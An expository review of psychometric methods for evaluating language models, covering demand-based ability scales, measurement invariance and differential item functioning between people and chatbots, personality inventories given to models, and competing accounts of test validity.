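Researchers can decide beforehand what each question demands instead of extracting abilities from scores. In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) wrote 18 rubrics for demands such as logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning and knowledge of the natural sciences. They used GPT-4o to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks on each rubric, from 0 to 5 or above. Its ratings agreed well with the consensus of five people on a sample.

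Fifteen language models then answered the questions. For each demand, the researchers fitted a curve of success against demand level, and defined a model's ability as the level at which it succeeds half the time. This ability doesn't depend on which other language models took the test, whereas difficulty and ability in item response theory do. In Paquin and Jain's audit, difficulties estimated from older language models correlated at 0.83 with those estimated from newer ones, well below the attainable 0.97. Ability measured against demand levels also shouldn't depend much on the mix of questions. In an example from Zhou and colleagues' 2025 preprint, Llama 3.1 405B had an ability of 4.3 in natural science knowledge and an accuracy of 62 per cent. Adding many copies of the hardest questions would cut its accuracy to below 40 per cent but leave its ability at 4.3.

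The scales can explain some puzzling results. A 14-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek scored 61.8 per cent on an olympiad mathematics benchmark and 59.1 per cent on GPQA, which demands less reasoning but more scientific knowledge. None of the 20 benchmarks that Zhou and colleagues rated covered a good range of the abilities it was meant to measure while keeping other demands low. The questions in a civil service examination meant to test logical reasoning differed mostly in the knowledge they required.

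In this approach, two abilities are distinct if many tasks could conceivably require a lot of one and little of the other. Reasoning and knowledge clearly meet that standard. This doesn't show that language models ever have one without the other, but the 15 ability profiles suggest that some might. Knowledge depended mostly on a model's size, while logical and quantitative reasoning were higher in models trained to write out a chain of reasoning, including some small ones.

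This is the best evidence so far that the two can separate, but it has gaps. The small reasoning models were Qwen models that DeepSeek had trained further, and the 15 models did not include the original Qwen models, so the comparison is between different families. The ability estimates also overlap, because the researchers estimated logical reasoning at level 4 using questions whose other demands were no higher than 4, and some of those questions may require a great deal of knowledge. The ratings do predict success on new material, which suggests that they capture something real. Predictions scored 0.84 for familiar benchmarks and 0.75 for benchmarks left out of the training data, where chance is 0.5.

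### Separating the abilities by intervention

If reasoning and knowledge are distinct but happen to rise together, a researcher has to change one on purpose to tell them apart. Developers could train some copies of one language model on new facts and others on multi-step problems that supply every fact needed, then give all the copies the four tests from the multitrait-multimethod table.

| Training | If the abilities are separate | If there is one ability |
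|---|---|---|
| New facts | Both knowledge tests rise | All four tests rise |
| Multi-step problems with facts supplied | Both reasoning tests rise | All four tests rise |

Both kinds of training are necessary. If training on new facts raised only the knowledge scores, the reasoning tests might be too hard or too easy to show any change. A rise in reasoning scores after the other kind of training would rule that out. Each ability also needs more than one test, because a gain on a single test could come from familiarity with its style, as with the copy trained on Benchmark A. If scores rose only on the multiple-choice tests, the training would have taught a method for answering multiple-choice questions.

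A reasoning test should supply the facts it requires, or use invented ones, so that extra knowledge can't help. The knowledge tests should cover the subjects of the new facts but not repeat the training sentences, because repeating them would test memory for particular wording.

A clean separation would show that each ability can change without the other in that language model, even if the two correlate at 0.965 across a leaderboard. If scores on all four tests rose after both kinds of training, the result would be harder to interpret. There might be one ability, or the multi-step problems might have taught some facts and the new facts some patterns of inference. Developers could check which by varying the mixture of facts and problems. The four gains should stay in the same proportions if there is one ability, but the proportions should shift with the mixture if there are two.

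## Giving the same test to people and to models

AI developers often report language models' scores on exams written for people. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, for example, compares the model's results on the SAT, GRE and LSAT, three American admissions tests, with the distribution of human scores. Treating this as a comparison of ability assumes that the exams measure the same thing in people and models. Psychometricians call this condition measurement invariance and usually check it across groups of people, such as men and women or speakers of different languages.

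Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use a definition that William Meredith published in 1993. In this report's notation it reads:

F(x | η, group) = F(x | η)

F is the distribution of possible scores. If the condition holds, a person and a language model with the same η have the same distribution of possible scores.

Researchers check the condition in steps. They fit the factor equation, xᵢ = νᵢ + λᵢη + εᵢ, to each group and see which parameters match across groups.

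| Step | What people and language models must share | What this allows |
|---|---|---|
| Configural invariance | The same tests belong to the same latent variables | Saying that the scores have the same structure |
| Metric invariance | The loadings, λ, as well | Treating a ten-point gap as the same amount of η in both groups |
| Scalar invariance | The intercepts, ν, as well | Comparing a person's level with a language model's |

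Meredith's definition is stricter than all three, because it also requires the errors to have the same distribution.

### Equal scores and unequal abilities

Suppose that a person's expected score on a mathematics test is 50 + 10η, and that a language model's is 65 + 10η because it has memorised some of the material. A person who scores 70 has η = 2, and a language model that scores 70 has η = 0.5. A language model with η = 0 should outscore a person with η = 1, by 65 to 60.

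The loadings are equal, so metric invariance holds and comparisons within each group are valid. A language model that scores 80 is one unit of η above one that scores 70, and the same is true of two people with those scores. Comparisons between language models become unreliable if only some of them have memorised the material, because two with the same score can then differ in ability.

If memorised answers help weak language models more than strong ones, the loadings differ too. Suppose a language model's expected score is 65 + 5η. Language models are then expected to score higher than equally able people below η = 3 and lower above it, with both groups expected to score 80 at η = 3.

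In practice researchers don't know η, so they can't always distinguish memorisation from ability. If memorisation adds 15 points on every test, and every test has a loading of 10, the scores are the same as if language models had memorised nothing and were 1.5 units more able, because 65 + 10η equals 50 + 10(η + 1.5). Every invariance check would pass. The checks can detect memorisation only when it helps more on some tests than on others, so researchers need at least a few tests that they know are free of it, such as problems written after the language models' training ended.

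### Questions that favour one group

The same idea applied to single questions is called differential item functioning, or DIF. In *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues describe it as occurring when test-takers of equal ability from different groups have systematically different chances of getting a question right. For instance, a mathematics question in difficult English puts a pupil who is still learning the language at a disadvantage.

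To estimate ability, they used the rest score, R, which is the number of other questions a test-taker got right. They then fitted this equation to each question:

log-odds of a right answer = β₀ + β₁R + β₂G + β₃(R × G)

G is 0 for people and 1 for chatbots. If β₃ is zero, chatbots have the same advantage, β₂, at every level of ability, as with the different intercepts in the mathematics example. Otherwise, the advantage changes with ability, as it does when loadings differ.

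Zeinfeld and colleagues used a 22-question chemistry diagnostic test that 931 high-school students had taken, and the 40-question quantitative section of a university entrance exam, which had over 4,800 test-takers. They gave both to six chatbots, an older and a newer version each of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and ran each chatbot 20 times. Their method flagged 10 questions on each test.

The average scores on the chemistry test were close, about 71 per cent for students and 76 per cent for chatbots, but the two groups did poorly on different questions.

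| Question | What it requires | Students right | Chatbots right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Knowing that table salt consists of ions, not atoms | 56% | 87% |
| 16 | Tracking concentration through several steps | 43% | 92% |
| 6 | Interpreting a diagram or symbolic labels | 92% | 48% |
| 14 | Working from the volume of a gas to a mass | 83% | 46% |

Two chemistry experts concluded that chatbots do better where fixed rules apply and avoid some common misconceptions, while students do better with diagrams, subtle wording and long calculations. This is a hypothesis to test on new questions, because the experts knew which questions favoured which group before they looked for reasons, and they did not examine the questions that weren't flagged as favouring either group. The diagram result means that chatbots are worse at part of chemistry if chemistry includes reading diagrams, but otherwise it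 means that difficulty reading diagrams is lowering their chemistry scores.

The flags seem fairly reliable. Zeinfeld and colleagues replaced the chatbots with random groups of human test-takers 50 times, and the method never flagged a question on the entrance exam. On the chemistry test, it wrongly flagged three questions in more than a tenth of the trials. All three barely correlated with the rest of the test, and one, question 5, is among the ten. An older method, which compares the groups within bands of similar rest scores, raised more false alarms. Its published results also show the opposite direction for every question that both methods flagged. This is probably a labelling mistake, because they show question 6 favouring chatbots.

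The 120 chatbot answer sheets came from only six systems, so one chatbot's quirk counts twenty times. The random groups couldn't reveal this weakness, because each student in them is a different person. DIF is also relative, because the estimate of ability comes from the other questions. If chatbots have memorised half of a test, their rest scores will be too high, and the questions they haven't memorised will seem biased against them.

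### Whether models behave like better candidates

A language model could outscore people and still satisfy measurement invariance if it differed from them only in being further along the same scale. The questions people find hardest should then be the ones the model is most likely to get wrong.

*Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models on 4 Spanish Health Professions* (García-Hidalgo, 2026) checked this with the January 2026 exams that Spanish doctors, nurses, psychologists and pharmacists take to enter specialty training. GPT-5.2 and three Claude models answered 839 questions in 12 combinations of model, reasoning effort and prompt. The best combination got 94.8 per cent right. Across the 828 questions with complete data, the share of people who answered a question correctly correlated at 0.40 with the share of combinations that did.

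The correlation of 0.40 is hard to interpret on its own because all 12 combinations were right on 668 of the 828 questions, which leaves little variation to correlate. García-Hidalgo therefore simulated a case where people and language models differ only in their position on a single scale, with the language models uniformly ahead. The simulated correlation was 0.63, with a likely range of 0.59 to 0.66. The observed 0.40 is well below that, although the 0.63 depends on how the simulation was set up.

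A language model that had learned human misconceptions should tend to choose the same wrong answers as people. In 672 errors, the language models chose the most common human mistake only about as often as the plausibility of the options would predict. This is consistent with the chemistry result, where chatbots avoided an answer designed to catch students who think salt is made of atoms.

Laboratory tasks allow a finer comparison, because psychologists know what kinds of mistake people make on them. In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave text versions of 13 such tasks to 54 open-weight language models. In the n-back task, the test-taker sees a series of items and must say whether each one matches the item a fixed number of places earlier. People sometimes wrongly report a match when they see a lure, an item that matches one at a nearby position instead. The language models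 made this mistake too, but they also wrongly reported matches far more often than people did on items that weren't lures. A researcher who checked only for the lure effect would have called the models' behaviour human-like.

Hou and colleagues also sorted the tasks into predefined cognitive groups and tested whether the groups helped to predict results. The predefined groups did no better than random groups of the same size. This is evidence against the first step, configural invariance, though it is weaker than the evidence a direct comparison of factor structures in the two populations would provide. Adapting a task to text may also change what it measures.

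### Personality inventories

Personality inventories fail more clearly at the first step. The Big Five inventories are supposed to measure openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. When 244 language models from 49 families answered one of them, differences between the models accounted for only 3 per cent of the variance in scores. Four of the five traits also correlated with one another at 0.92 or more, so they were in effect a single factor. The researchers got these results even though they had picked the inventory whose statements best suited language models.

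Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, compared the structure of two personality questionnaires in people and in three language models. They concluded that the questionnaires do not measure similar constructs in people and in models, and that the constructs may not exist in language models.

Apparent matches need checking as well. Researchers often compare two sets of loadings, a and b, with a congruence coefficient:

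φ = Σab ÷ √(Σa² × Σb²)

A φ of 1 means that the loadings have the same pattern. But if two statements have loadings of 0.8 and 0.4 in people, and 0.4 and 0.8 in language models, the pattern is reversed and φ is still 0.80 (0.64 ÷ 0.80). *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) reports an average φ of 0.859 for language models that answered a 17-item questionnaire about engagement at work in place of human respondents. Chance would give 0.764. Ten of the models did no better than chance, including one with a φ of 0.856.

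A language model's test answers also may not predict its behaviour. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, ranked models by their scores on tests of sexism, racism and morality, and the rankings did not match how the models behaved in related tasks. *GYROval* (2026) cites work with similar results for values, where the correlations between the values a model professes and how it rates or chooses actions were mostly below 0.3.

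These findings should not be applied to ability tests. One reason is the response bias that Meyer and colleagues measured. Another is that personality statements, unlike chemistry questions, are about feelings and habits that a language model may not have.

### What counts as a person

A factor analysis of human scores has one row for each person. For AI scores, researchers have to decide what each row represents. According to *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), researchers usually treat either one language model or several, with varied prompts, as the population.

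| What each row is | Why the rows differ | What a common factor describes |
|---|---|---|
| A language model | Size, data and training | Differences between developers' products |
| A fine-tuned version of one model | Extra training | What the extra training changes |
| One run of the same model | Chance, or the wording of the prompt | Answers that vary together from run to run |
| A persona described in the prompt | The person described | How the model expects people's traits to go together |

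The choice can change the result completely. Suppose that two scales each have a share s of their variance between language models, and the rest between runs of the same model. If a researcher puts every run in one table, the correlation between the scales is

pooled correlation = s × (correlation between models) + (1 − s) × (correlation within models)

Suppose the correlation is 0.9 between language models and 0.1 within them. The pooled correlation is 0.58 if s is 0.6, but only 0.12 if s is 0.03, as in the Big Five data. Averaging each model's runs first would give a correlation close to 0.9, provided there were enough runs to remove the noise. Depending on the method they used, researchers would therefore report either a single trait or two nearly unrelated ones from the same answers.

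Ability benchmark data usually have one row for each language model. Haznitrama and colleagues analysed 156 models in this format and found that one factor accounted for 75 per cent of the variance. Zeinfeld and colleagues used repeated runs instead, and leaderboards include many near-copies of the same few models. Independently trained language models with one row each would be the closest equivalent to a sample of people, but few such models exist. Even the 244 models in the Big Five data came from 49 families.

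Language models produce the most human-looking results when given personas. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* gave 14 models the answers of 272 real people to one psychological scale and asked the models to predict those people's answers to six others. The predicted answers reproduced the human pattern of correlations between scales but exaggerated it, even compared with human correlations corrected for measurement error. *Plausible but Not Valid* reports a similar exaggeration. On all four of its questionnaires, the general factor's share of the common variance was 8 to 12 percentage points larger in the language models' answers than in people's.

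*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) tested invariance with "twins", personas based on real people. When the prompts contained only demographic information, Gemma 4's and gpt-oss-120b's twins grouped the Big Five statements as people do. DeepSeek's twins did too, apart from one reverse-scored statement about openness, while Qwen's misplaced several statements. When the prompts instead described the human counterparts' results in experiments on biased judgement, Qwen's twins failed the configural check. Adding more information to the prompts improved the match for some models and worsened it for others.

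So the five factors can be missing when each row is a language model and still appear when each row is a persona. Similarly, if a novelist filled in believable questionnaires for fifty characters, a factor analysis of the answers would reveal what the novelist thinks people are like, but little about the novelist's own personality.

### The case against human tests

Sühr and colleagues argue that researchers should stop evaluating AI with tests designed for humans and develop tests specific to AI. They compare current practice to strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but the robot has no pulse, so a reading of zero would not mean it had died.

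The argument starts with how psychologists build a test. They define a construct, write items for a particular population, fit a measurement model to a sample from it, and revise the items until the model fits. One Big Five inventory, for example, was designed for English-speaking adults aged 18 to 89. Its scores have their usual meaning only for people like those in the sample.

Language models don't belong to that population, so the loadings may be different for them. The personality results support this well. There is less evidence from ability tests, but it points the same way.

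The next premise is that the construct applies to language models. Psychologists define personality by differences in how people think, feel and behave, and human bodies and social lives shape those differences. Sühr and colleagues argue that even if factor loadings matched between people and a language model, that would not prove the model has personality in this sense. The persona results illustrate their argument.

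They also think the usual evidence for human-like traits is too easy to obtain. A study may report that a language model's average Big Five scores are close to the human averages, which in one large sample lie between 2.89 and 3.66 on a scale from 1 to 5. A model that answers 4 to everything scores 4 on each forward-keyed statement and 2 on each reversed one, so it averages 3 if there are equal numbers of both. A theory should face a test that it would probably fail if it were false, but a model can pass this one by giving the same answer to every statement.

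These premises justify requiring validation before anyone interprets an AI's score as a human trait, but they don't justify giving up human tests altogether. Researchers have to give a test to language models to find out whether it works the same way for them, and Sühr and colleagues themselves recommend such checks. Some uses don't depend on invariance. For example, an examination board worried about cheating needs to know which questions a chatbot can answer, regardless of what ability produces the answers.

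The comparison with a heart-rate monitor also fits personality tests better than ability tests. If a language model answers 95 per cent of an exam correctly, that remains true even if the exam fails every check of invariance. But those failures would cast doubt on the further claim that the model has the competence of a person with the same mark.

### Starting from human constructs

Defenders of human constructs can reply that words such as "reasoning" got their meaning from what people do. Suppose researchers discard every human test, write thousands of new tasks for AI, and find a factor that fits the scores well. They still have to name the factor, and if they call it "reasoning", they need to show that it resembles what people mean by the word, which brings the human construct back. Calling it "factor 1" would avoid that but leave people outside the field unsure whether to rely on it.

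Zhou and colleagues make the related complaint that factors extracted from scores are hard to interpret and depend strongly on the systems and benchmarks in the sample. Their own scales partly avoid both problems because they start from demands that people can describe, such as logical reasoning.

Tests written for AI have also had measurement problems. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes a questionnaire written for language models. The researchers had planned to choose the number of factors by a standard rule, but it gave 19, most of them small effects of method, so they compared several solutions and chose five. A strict confirmatory model then missed the fit criteria they had set in advance, and they switched to a more flexible one. The language models' self-reports still did not match their behavior.

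Researchers can measure a human construct in language models without using the human questionnaire. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) accepts that models' answers to standard questionnaires usually have a structure unlike the human one, but it describes a method that infers values from free text and largely recovered the arrangement of values that the psychologist Shalom Schwartz found in people. Another method, which used detailed scenarios, produced sensible relations between traits, such as a strong negative correlation between agreeableness and the "dark" traits, which include narcissism. In these cases, the questionnaire format caused at least part of the problem.

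Sühr and colleagues leave room for this, since they expect some AI traits to overlap with human constructs. A reasonable compromise is to take the definition from the human construct, write items that suit language models, and check the new test on them from the beginning. Freiesleben warns that a familiar word encourages readers to expect the rest of the human ability too. Researchers who use the word "reasoning" should therefore state which of those expectations they have checked.

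### What a failure of invariance does not show

If a test fails a check of invariance, equal scores may not mean equal ability, but the language model may still have the ability. In the mathematics example, the intercepts differ by 15 points, yet a language model that scores 95 has a higher ability (η = 3) than a person who scores 75 (η = 2.5). Similarly, a pupil who takes a mathematics exam in a foreign language may be a good mathematician, even though the exam doesn't measure that pupil's mathematics the way it measures other pupils'.

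People and language models can also find different questions hard even when both have the ability being tested. Tracking concentrations through several steps tires people, while a language model may have trouble reading the diagram. Both could understand the chemistry, or the model could be repeating worked solutions from its training data. The DIF results fit either explanation, and Zeinfeld and colleagues acknowledge that the newest chatbots may have seen the questions before.

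Failing to find a factor is even weaker evidence that a trait is absent. Factor analysis relies on differences between those tested, so a study of adults who were all the same height would find no height factor. If language models differ little from one another on the Big Five, their answers can't show whether they share a trait at the same level, have no traits, or have traits that the inventory doesn't ask about. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) explores the last possibility by examining what structure emerges when varied language models answer human questionnaires, without assuming that it will match the human one.

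## Three accounts of what makes a measurement valid

A test can pass every invariance check and still not measure what its name suggests, because these checks can't detect memorisation that helps equally on every test. Psychologists have debated since the 1950s what makes a test's name correct, and three answers have been the most influential. In the network account, validity depends on how scores relate to other observations. In the inferential account, it depends on what people conclude from scores and how they use them. In the causal account, a real attribute must produce the differences in scores.

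### Meaning from a network of laws

Some tests can be checked against an obvious standard. An employer, for example, can compare aptitude test scores with later job performance. Cronbach and Meehl were concerned with tests that have no such standard, like tests of anxiety. They proposed that a construct gets its meaning from the laws in which it occurs, and called a connected system of these laws a nomological network. A law can connect two observable things, two constructs, or a construct and something observable, but at least some of the laws must involve observations.

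One of their examples is a test, X, whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation is enough to show how well X predicts sweating, but anyone who claims that X measures proneness to anxiety needs more evidence, because X might measure academic ambition instead. Suppose X also correlates at 0.45 with other students' ratings of tenseness, at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, and hardly at all with social class or career aims. A theory of anxiety can explain this pattern better than academic ambition can.

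The network can include experiments as well as correlations. If coaching improves pupils' intellectual work at school as well as their test scores, the test has some validity as a measure of intellectual functioning. If coaching improves only the scores, that counts against the test. The same reasoning applies when a developer trains a language model on problems in the style of a benchmark.

For Cronbach and Meehl, validity is a matter of degree, and researchers can sometimes put limits on it. Suppose creativity is defined as independent of knowledge, but a creativity test correlates at 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Then at least 0.40², or 16 per cent, of the test's reliable variance is irrelevant to creativity. If the test also correlates at 0.60 with a laboratory task that calls for creativity, a tentative lower limit on the relevant share is 36 per cent. Creativity would then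 account for between 36 and 84 per cent of the reliable variance.

When a prediction fails, the test may be measuring something else, the theory may be wrong, or the experiment may have been flawed. The failure alone doesn't show which. People who use the construct must also accept roughly the same network. If one researcher counts only open attacks as aggression and another includes repressed hostility, evidence that convinces the second that a test measures aggression may convince the first that it doesn't. Researchers who disagree about whether reasoning means reaching right answers or taking valid steps have the same problem.

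### Validity of interpretations and uses

The psychologist Samuel Messick applied "valid" to the inferences and actions that people base on test scores, rather than to the tests. His 1989 definition, quoted in Borsboom's dissertation, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, describes validity as "an integrated evaluative judgment" of how well evidence and theory support those inferences and actions. Michael Kane later refined this approach. In Freiesleben's summary, both ask whether the evidence and assumptions behind an interpretation are good enough, and Messick also considers the ethical consequences of using the scores.

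On this account, the same score can be valid for one purpose and not for another. A high score on a benchmark of legal questions might justify predicting that a language model will answer similar questions well. It wouldn't by itself justify letting the model advise clients unsupervised, where one bad mistake could matter more than average performance. Cronbach and Meehl had already moved toward this view when they wrote, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences."

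Borsboom objects with an invented test whose only instruction is to write down a number between 70 and 130. The interpretation "these scores measure no psychological attribute" has excellent support, so it is valid on Messick's account, but the test is plainly not valid. A defender of Messick could reply that the account covers only interpretations of the form "this test measures that attribute". Borsboom thinks this restriction leads back to the simple question of whether such a statement is true.

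In *Validity and Truth*, Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh tried to define validity that way. On their definition, a test is valid for measuring intelligence if and only if it is true that its scores measure intelligence. They found that whether this is true depends on what "measure" means. If measurement requires numbers that preserve observed relations between people, IQ tests don't measure intelligence, because people with different patterns of answers can get the same total. If intelligence is just the expected score on the test, every IQ test trivially measures it. If intelligence is a latent variable, a test measures it only when expected scores rise with that variable and depend on nothing else once it is held fixed. To their surprise, they concluded that Messick had been right to say that validity involves values, because nothing in logic or the data forces a choice between these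 meanings. Borsboom rejected this conclusion soon afterwards.

### An attribute that causes the scores

*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) defines a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's results. If intelligence does not exist, no test can measure it. If it exists but plays no part in producing IQ scores, IQ tests measure something else or nothing.

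Borsboom argues that correlations can't replace the causal condition. The loudness of thunder and the brightness of lightning may correlate perfectly, because both depend on the strength of the discharge and its distance from the observer. But a microphone that records the thunder isn't measuring the lightning. Similarly, height and weight correlate at about 0.80, but bathroom scales don't measure height.

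This definition makes validity a yes-or-no property. A valid test can still be very unreliable if the attribute affects the scores but a lot of noise does too. The definition also separates validity from validation, the research that tries to establish it, so a test can be valid before anyone has shown that it is. Borsboom and colleagues think validation should study how an attribute affects scores, not how it relates to other attributes.

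Ramminger and Jacobs, in *Exploring perspectives on validity in conceptual psychometrics*, point out that the network and causal accounts both treat validity as a criterion of successful measurement, whereas critics such as Borgstede and Eggert regard appeals to validity as unscientific folk psychology. The same criticism could apply to "reasoning", which was an everyday word long before anyone tested a language model.

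### One claim judged in three ways

Suppose a developer claims that a benchmark measures reasoning in language models. Under the network account, the developer has to state a theory of reasoning and show that the scores behave as the theory predicts. The scores should correlate more strongly with those on other reasoning tests than with those on knowledge tests, and they should rise after training that, according to the theory, improves reasoning.

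Under the inferential account, the developer must say what the scores are for. If a company will use them to choose a system for planning deliveries, the best evidence is how well high-scoring systems plan deliveries and how serious their mistakes are. Under the causal account, the developer has to show that language models really differ in reasoning and that these differences cause the differences in scores. Experiments that change only reasoning would be strong evidence.

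The three accounts can give different verdicts on the same benchmark:

| Situation | Network account | Inferential account | Causal account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores depend on exposure to worked solutions, which happens to rise in step with reasoning | Valid, as far as the correlations show | Valid for ranking these models, doubtful for new ones | Not valid |
| Reasoning produces the differences in scores, but they don't correlate with working memory as the theory predicts | Not valid, unless the theory changes | Depends on the use | Valid |
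| Reasoning produces the differences and the correlations fit, but a hospital uses the scores to choose a system for unsupervised diagnosis | Valid | Not valid for this use without more evidence | Valid |

The accounts also interpret existing evidence differently. Desai and colleagues found that rankings on different reasoning benchmarks often agreed no more closely with each other than with rankings on knowledge benchmarks. On the network account, this counts against either the claim that those benchmarks measure a separate ability called reasoning or the theory that predicted a difference. On the causal account, it settles little, because two real attributes can rise together. The distinction may not matter to a buyer who needs both knowledge and reasoning.

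### Whether latent variables have to be real

Borsboom and colleagues (2003) argue that a factor model makes little sense unless its users assume that the factor exists. Many researchers would prefer to fit the model without deciding whether the factor exists, and Borsboom and colleagues consider two ways of avoiding the assumption.

If the latent variable, η, is only a weighted sum of scores, as an operationalist says, then a test made of items a and b has a different η from a test made of items b and c, and the two tests cannot be said to measure the same ability. Adaptive testing, in which people answer different questions but are placed on one scale, would make no sense either. The same problem arises for the Epoch Capabilities Index, which compares language models tested on different benchmarks. An operationalist could say that the index is convenient, but not that it estimates one capability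 from different evidence.

Constructivists regard η as a useful fiction. Borsboom and colleagues object that researchers usually choose a reflective model because they think the attribute causes the answers. Their point about error applies here too, since an estimate of η can be wrong only if η has a true value.

Their most technical argument concerns equivalent models. Suppose a model with one ability and a model with two correlated abilities fit the same scores equally well. An analyst who estimates the correlation between the two abilities assumes that the two-ability model is true. For a constructivist, "true" can mean only "fits the scores", so assuming that the two-ability model is true amounts to assuming that the one-ability model is true. The analyst would then be estimating a correlation between two abilities while assuming that there is only one. A realist avoids this problem by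 holding that at most one of the models describes what is really there.

Borsboom and colleagues accept that a clever constructivist might find a way around their argument. They also accept the use of factor analysis simply to condense data, although they consider it ad hoc. Their argument applies to anyone who says that a language model did well *because* it ranks high on a factor, but not to someone who only wants to predict scores on a new benchmark.

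The argument is about what the model assumes, and a good fit doesn't show that the assumption is true. Borsboom and colleagues cite a 1978 demonstration in which people tossed coins and a researcher treated the results as answers to test items. The results perfectly fitted the Rasch model, a standard single-ability model, though nobody thinks that coin-tossing ability produced them. The correlations that support five continuous personality factors would also fit a model with six distinct types of person equally well.

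### Causes between systems and causes within one

Borsboom and colleagues argue that a factor model fitted to many people explains only why some people score higher than others, even if the latent variable is real. On their view, the model can't support the statement that Einstein couldn't have come up with E = mc² without extraordinary intelligence, because that statement seems to describe something at work inside Einstein.

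They describe Einstein continuing the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. He reads the numbers, tries out some rules in working memory, realises that each number is the sum of the two before it, and writes 13. Perception, memory and insight are steps in this process, but intelligence isn't. So "If Einstein had been less intelligent, he would have scored lower" means only that a less intelligent person in his place would have scored lower.

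Differences in height between people and changes in one person's height lie on the same dimension, because platform shoes would help Einstein reach a high shelf in the same way that being taller helps someone else. Researchers would have to show that this is also true of intelligence. In one set of simulations, each person's scores over time followed a different factor structure, yet a model with one or two factors still fit the differences between people very well.

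Borsboom and colleagues therefore distinguish three kinds of construct. A locally homogeneous construct has the same structure within each individual as between individuals. A locally heterogeneous construct has different structures in different individuals. A locally irrelevant construct varies between individuals but not within them.

The philosopher Naftali Weinberger objected that a cause can't exist only between people. His objection, which Borsboom (2015) describes in *What is causal about individual differences?*, relies on Judea Pearl's theory of causation. In that theory, a cause for a whole population must also be a cause for some part of it, and Weinberger takes this part to be at least one person. On this reading, there must be someone whose test scores would change if we changed their intelligence.

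Borsboom replies that a position on a latent variable is only a position relative to other people. If *g* is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, saying that John's *g* is 1 means that 84 per cent of people are below him. We could lower his *g* to 0 by changing John, or by leaving John unchanged and raising everyone else's by one standard deviation. Similarly, Vincenzo Nibali, who won the 2014 Tour de France, could have lost his yellow jersey without riding any slower, if someone else had ridden faster. Smoking is different, since John would still be a smoker if he were the last person on Earth.

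The reply works only if the test scores are relative too, as Borsboom acknowledges. Take a benchmark with an intercept of 60 per cent and a loading of 13.5 points, on which a language model with η = 1 should score 73.5 per cent. Suppose that newer models raise the average ability by one standard deviation, and a researcher resets the scale so that the new average is zero. The old model's η is now 0, but it still answers 73.5 per cent of the questions correctly, so the intercept rises from 60 to 73.5. The model's η fell only because its standing relative to other models changed, and people who say that a model solved a problem because it can reason mean more than its standing. Borsboom agrees that the purely relative reading is neither plausible nor satisfying, and defends it only as logically possible.

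So a factor's good fit across language models isn't evidence of a reasoning mechanism inside any of them. One model might work through steps and another might recall similar problems, and a single factor could still describe the differences between their scores. If the factor were size, as Kearns suspects it largely is, it would be locally irrelevant, since a released model has a fixed number of parameters. Size could help explain why one model outscores another, but not why a particular model gets one question right and the next one wrong.

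Developers are better placed than psychologists to meet Weinberger's demand. They can build a larger version of a model with the same training data and see how the scores change. The larger version is arguably a different system, which would make this still a comparison between systems. Developers can avoid this problem by training one existing model further. If its scores changed in the pattern that the factor predicts, the factor would describe something that can vary within that model as well as between models.

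### Freiesleben's argument against the causal and inferential accounts

Freiesleben compares the three accounts as foundations for research on language models and recommends the network account, arguing that the causal account requires too much, the inferential account provides too little, and the network account avoids both faults.

The first premise is that the causal account needs reasoning to exist as an attribute of language models, and it is unclear what that would mean beyond behaviour that resembles human reasoning. Freiesleben considers three replies. The first is that interpretability research, which studies how language models work internally, could find the attribute. The second is to accept that benchmarks measure no capabilities, which Freiesleben finds too restrictive because talk of capabilities helps people describe and predict what a system will do. The third is that the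 capability is the behaviour. But behaviour on one set of tasks doesn't cause behaviour on another, so this version of the causal account closely resembles the network account.

The answer to the last reply seems right, but usefulness is a weak answer to the second reply, because a composite can help people predict behaviour without measuring a capability. Borsboom jokes that a well-known intelligence test comes in a big, heavy box that is very useful for hitting people, which doesn't make the test valid for that purpose.

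The premise also overstates what the causal account requires. Borsboom requires only that differences in intelligence cause differences in IQ scores, and leaves open what happens inside each person. By that standard, language models don't need a separate reasoning component. Researchers could get causal evidence without looking inside a model, by training some copies of it on facts and others on multi-step problems. If nobody has such evidence yet, the causal account implies that we don't know whether the benchmark is valid, which is uncomfortable for a developer but isn't an objection to the account.

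The premise about the inferential account is that it leaves the construct vague. Freiesleben says that Messick and Kane concentrate on what follows from a score, so they offer little help in defining a construct such as reasoning. He also says that once validity includes ethics and consequences, it is hard to say where anyone establishes it. The best support for the premise is that Kane accepts it in part. He holds that inferences about theoretical constructs usually need a nomological network to support them.

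This makes the inferential account incomplete but not mistaken. Freiesleben expects it to become more useful once researchers have better theories of language models' capabilities and attention turns to the legal and ethical implications of scores. But one of Freiesleben's examples is someone who uses reasoning scores to choose a language model for filling in tax forms. That person needs to know now whether the inference is sound, even without a finished theory of reasoning.

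### Whether interpretability could supply the causal evidence

Freiesleben accepts that interpretability researchers have found some internal mechanisms, but says that most concern narrow things, such as facts about Paris, the Golden Gate Bridge, or addition. The causal account would require a reliable connection between internal structures and behaviour across the many tasks that people call reasoning. Researchers have changed Othello-GPT's moves by editing its internal representation of the board, which shows that this kind of evidence is possible, but a board position is much simpler than an ability to reason.

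Suppose researchers found a mechanism in a language model that carries intermediate results from one step of a problem to the next. If switching it off halved the model's accuracy on multi-step problems in law, chemistry and chess but did not affect its recall of facts, that would be good evidence of a cause inside that model, and much stronger evidence than a correlation.

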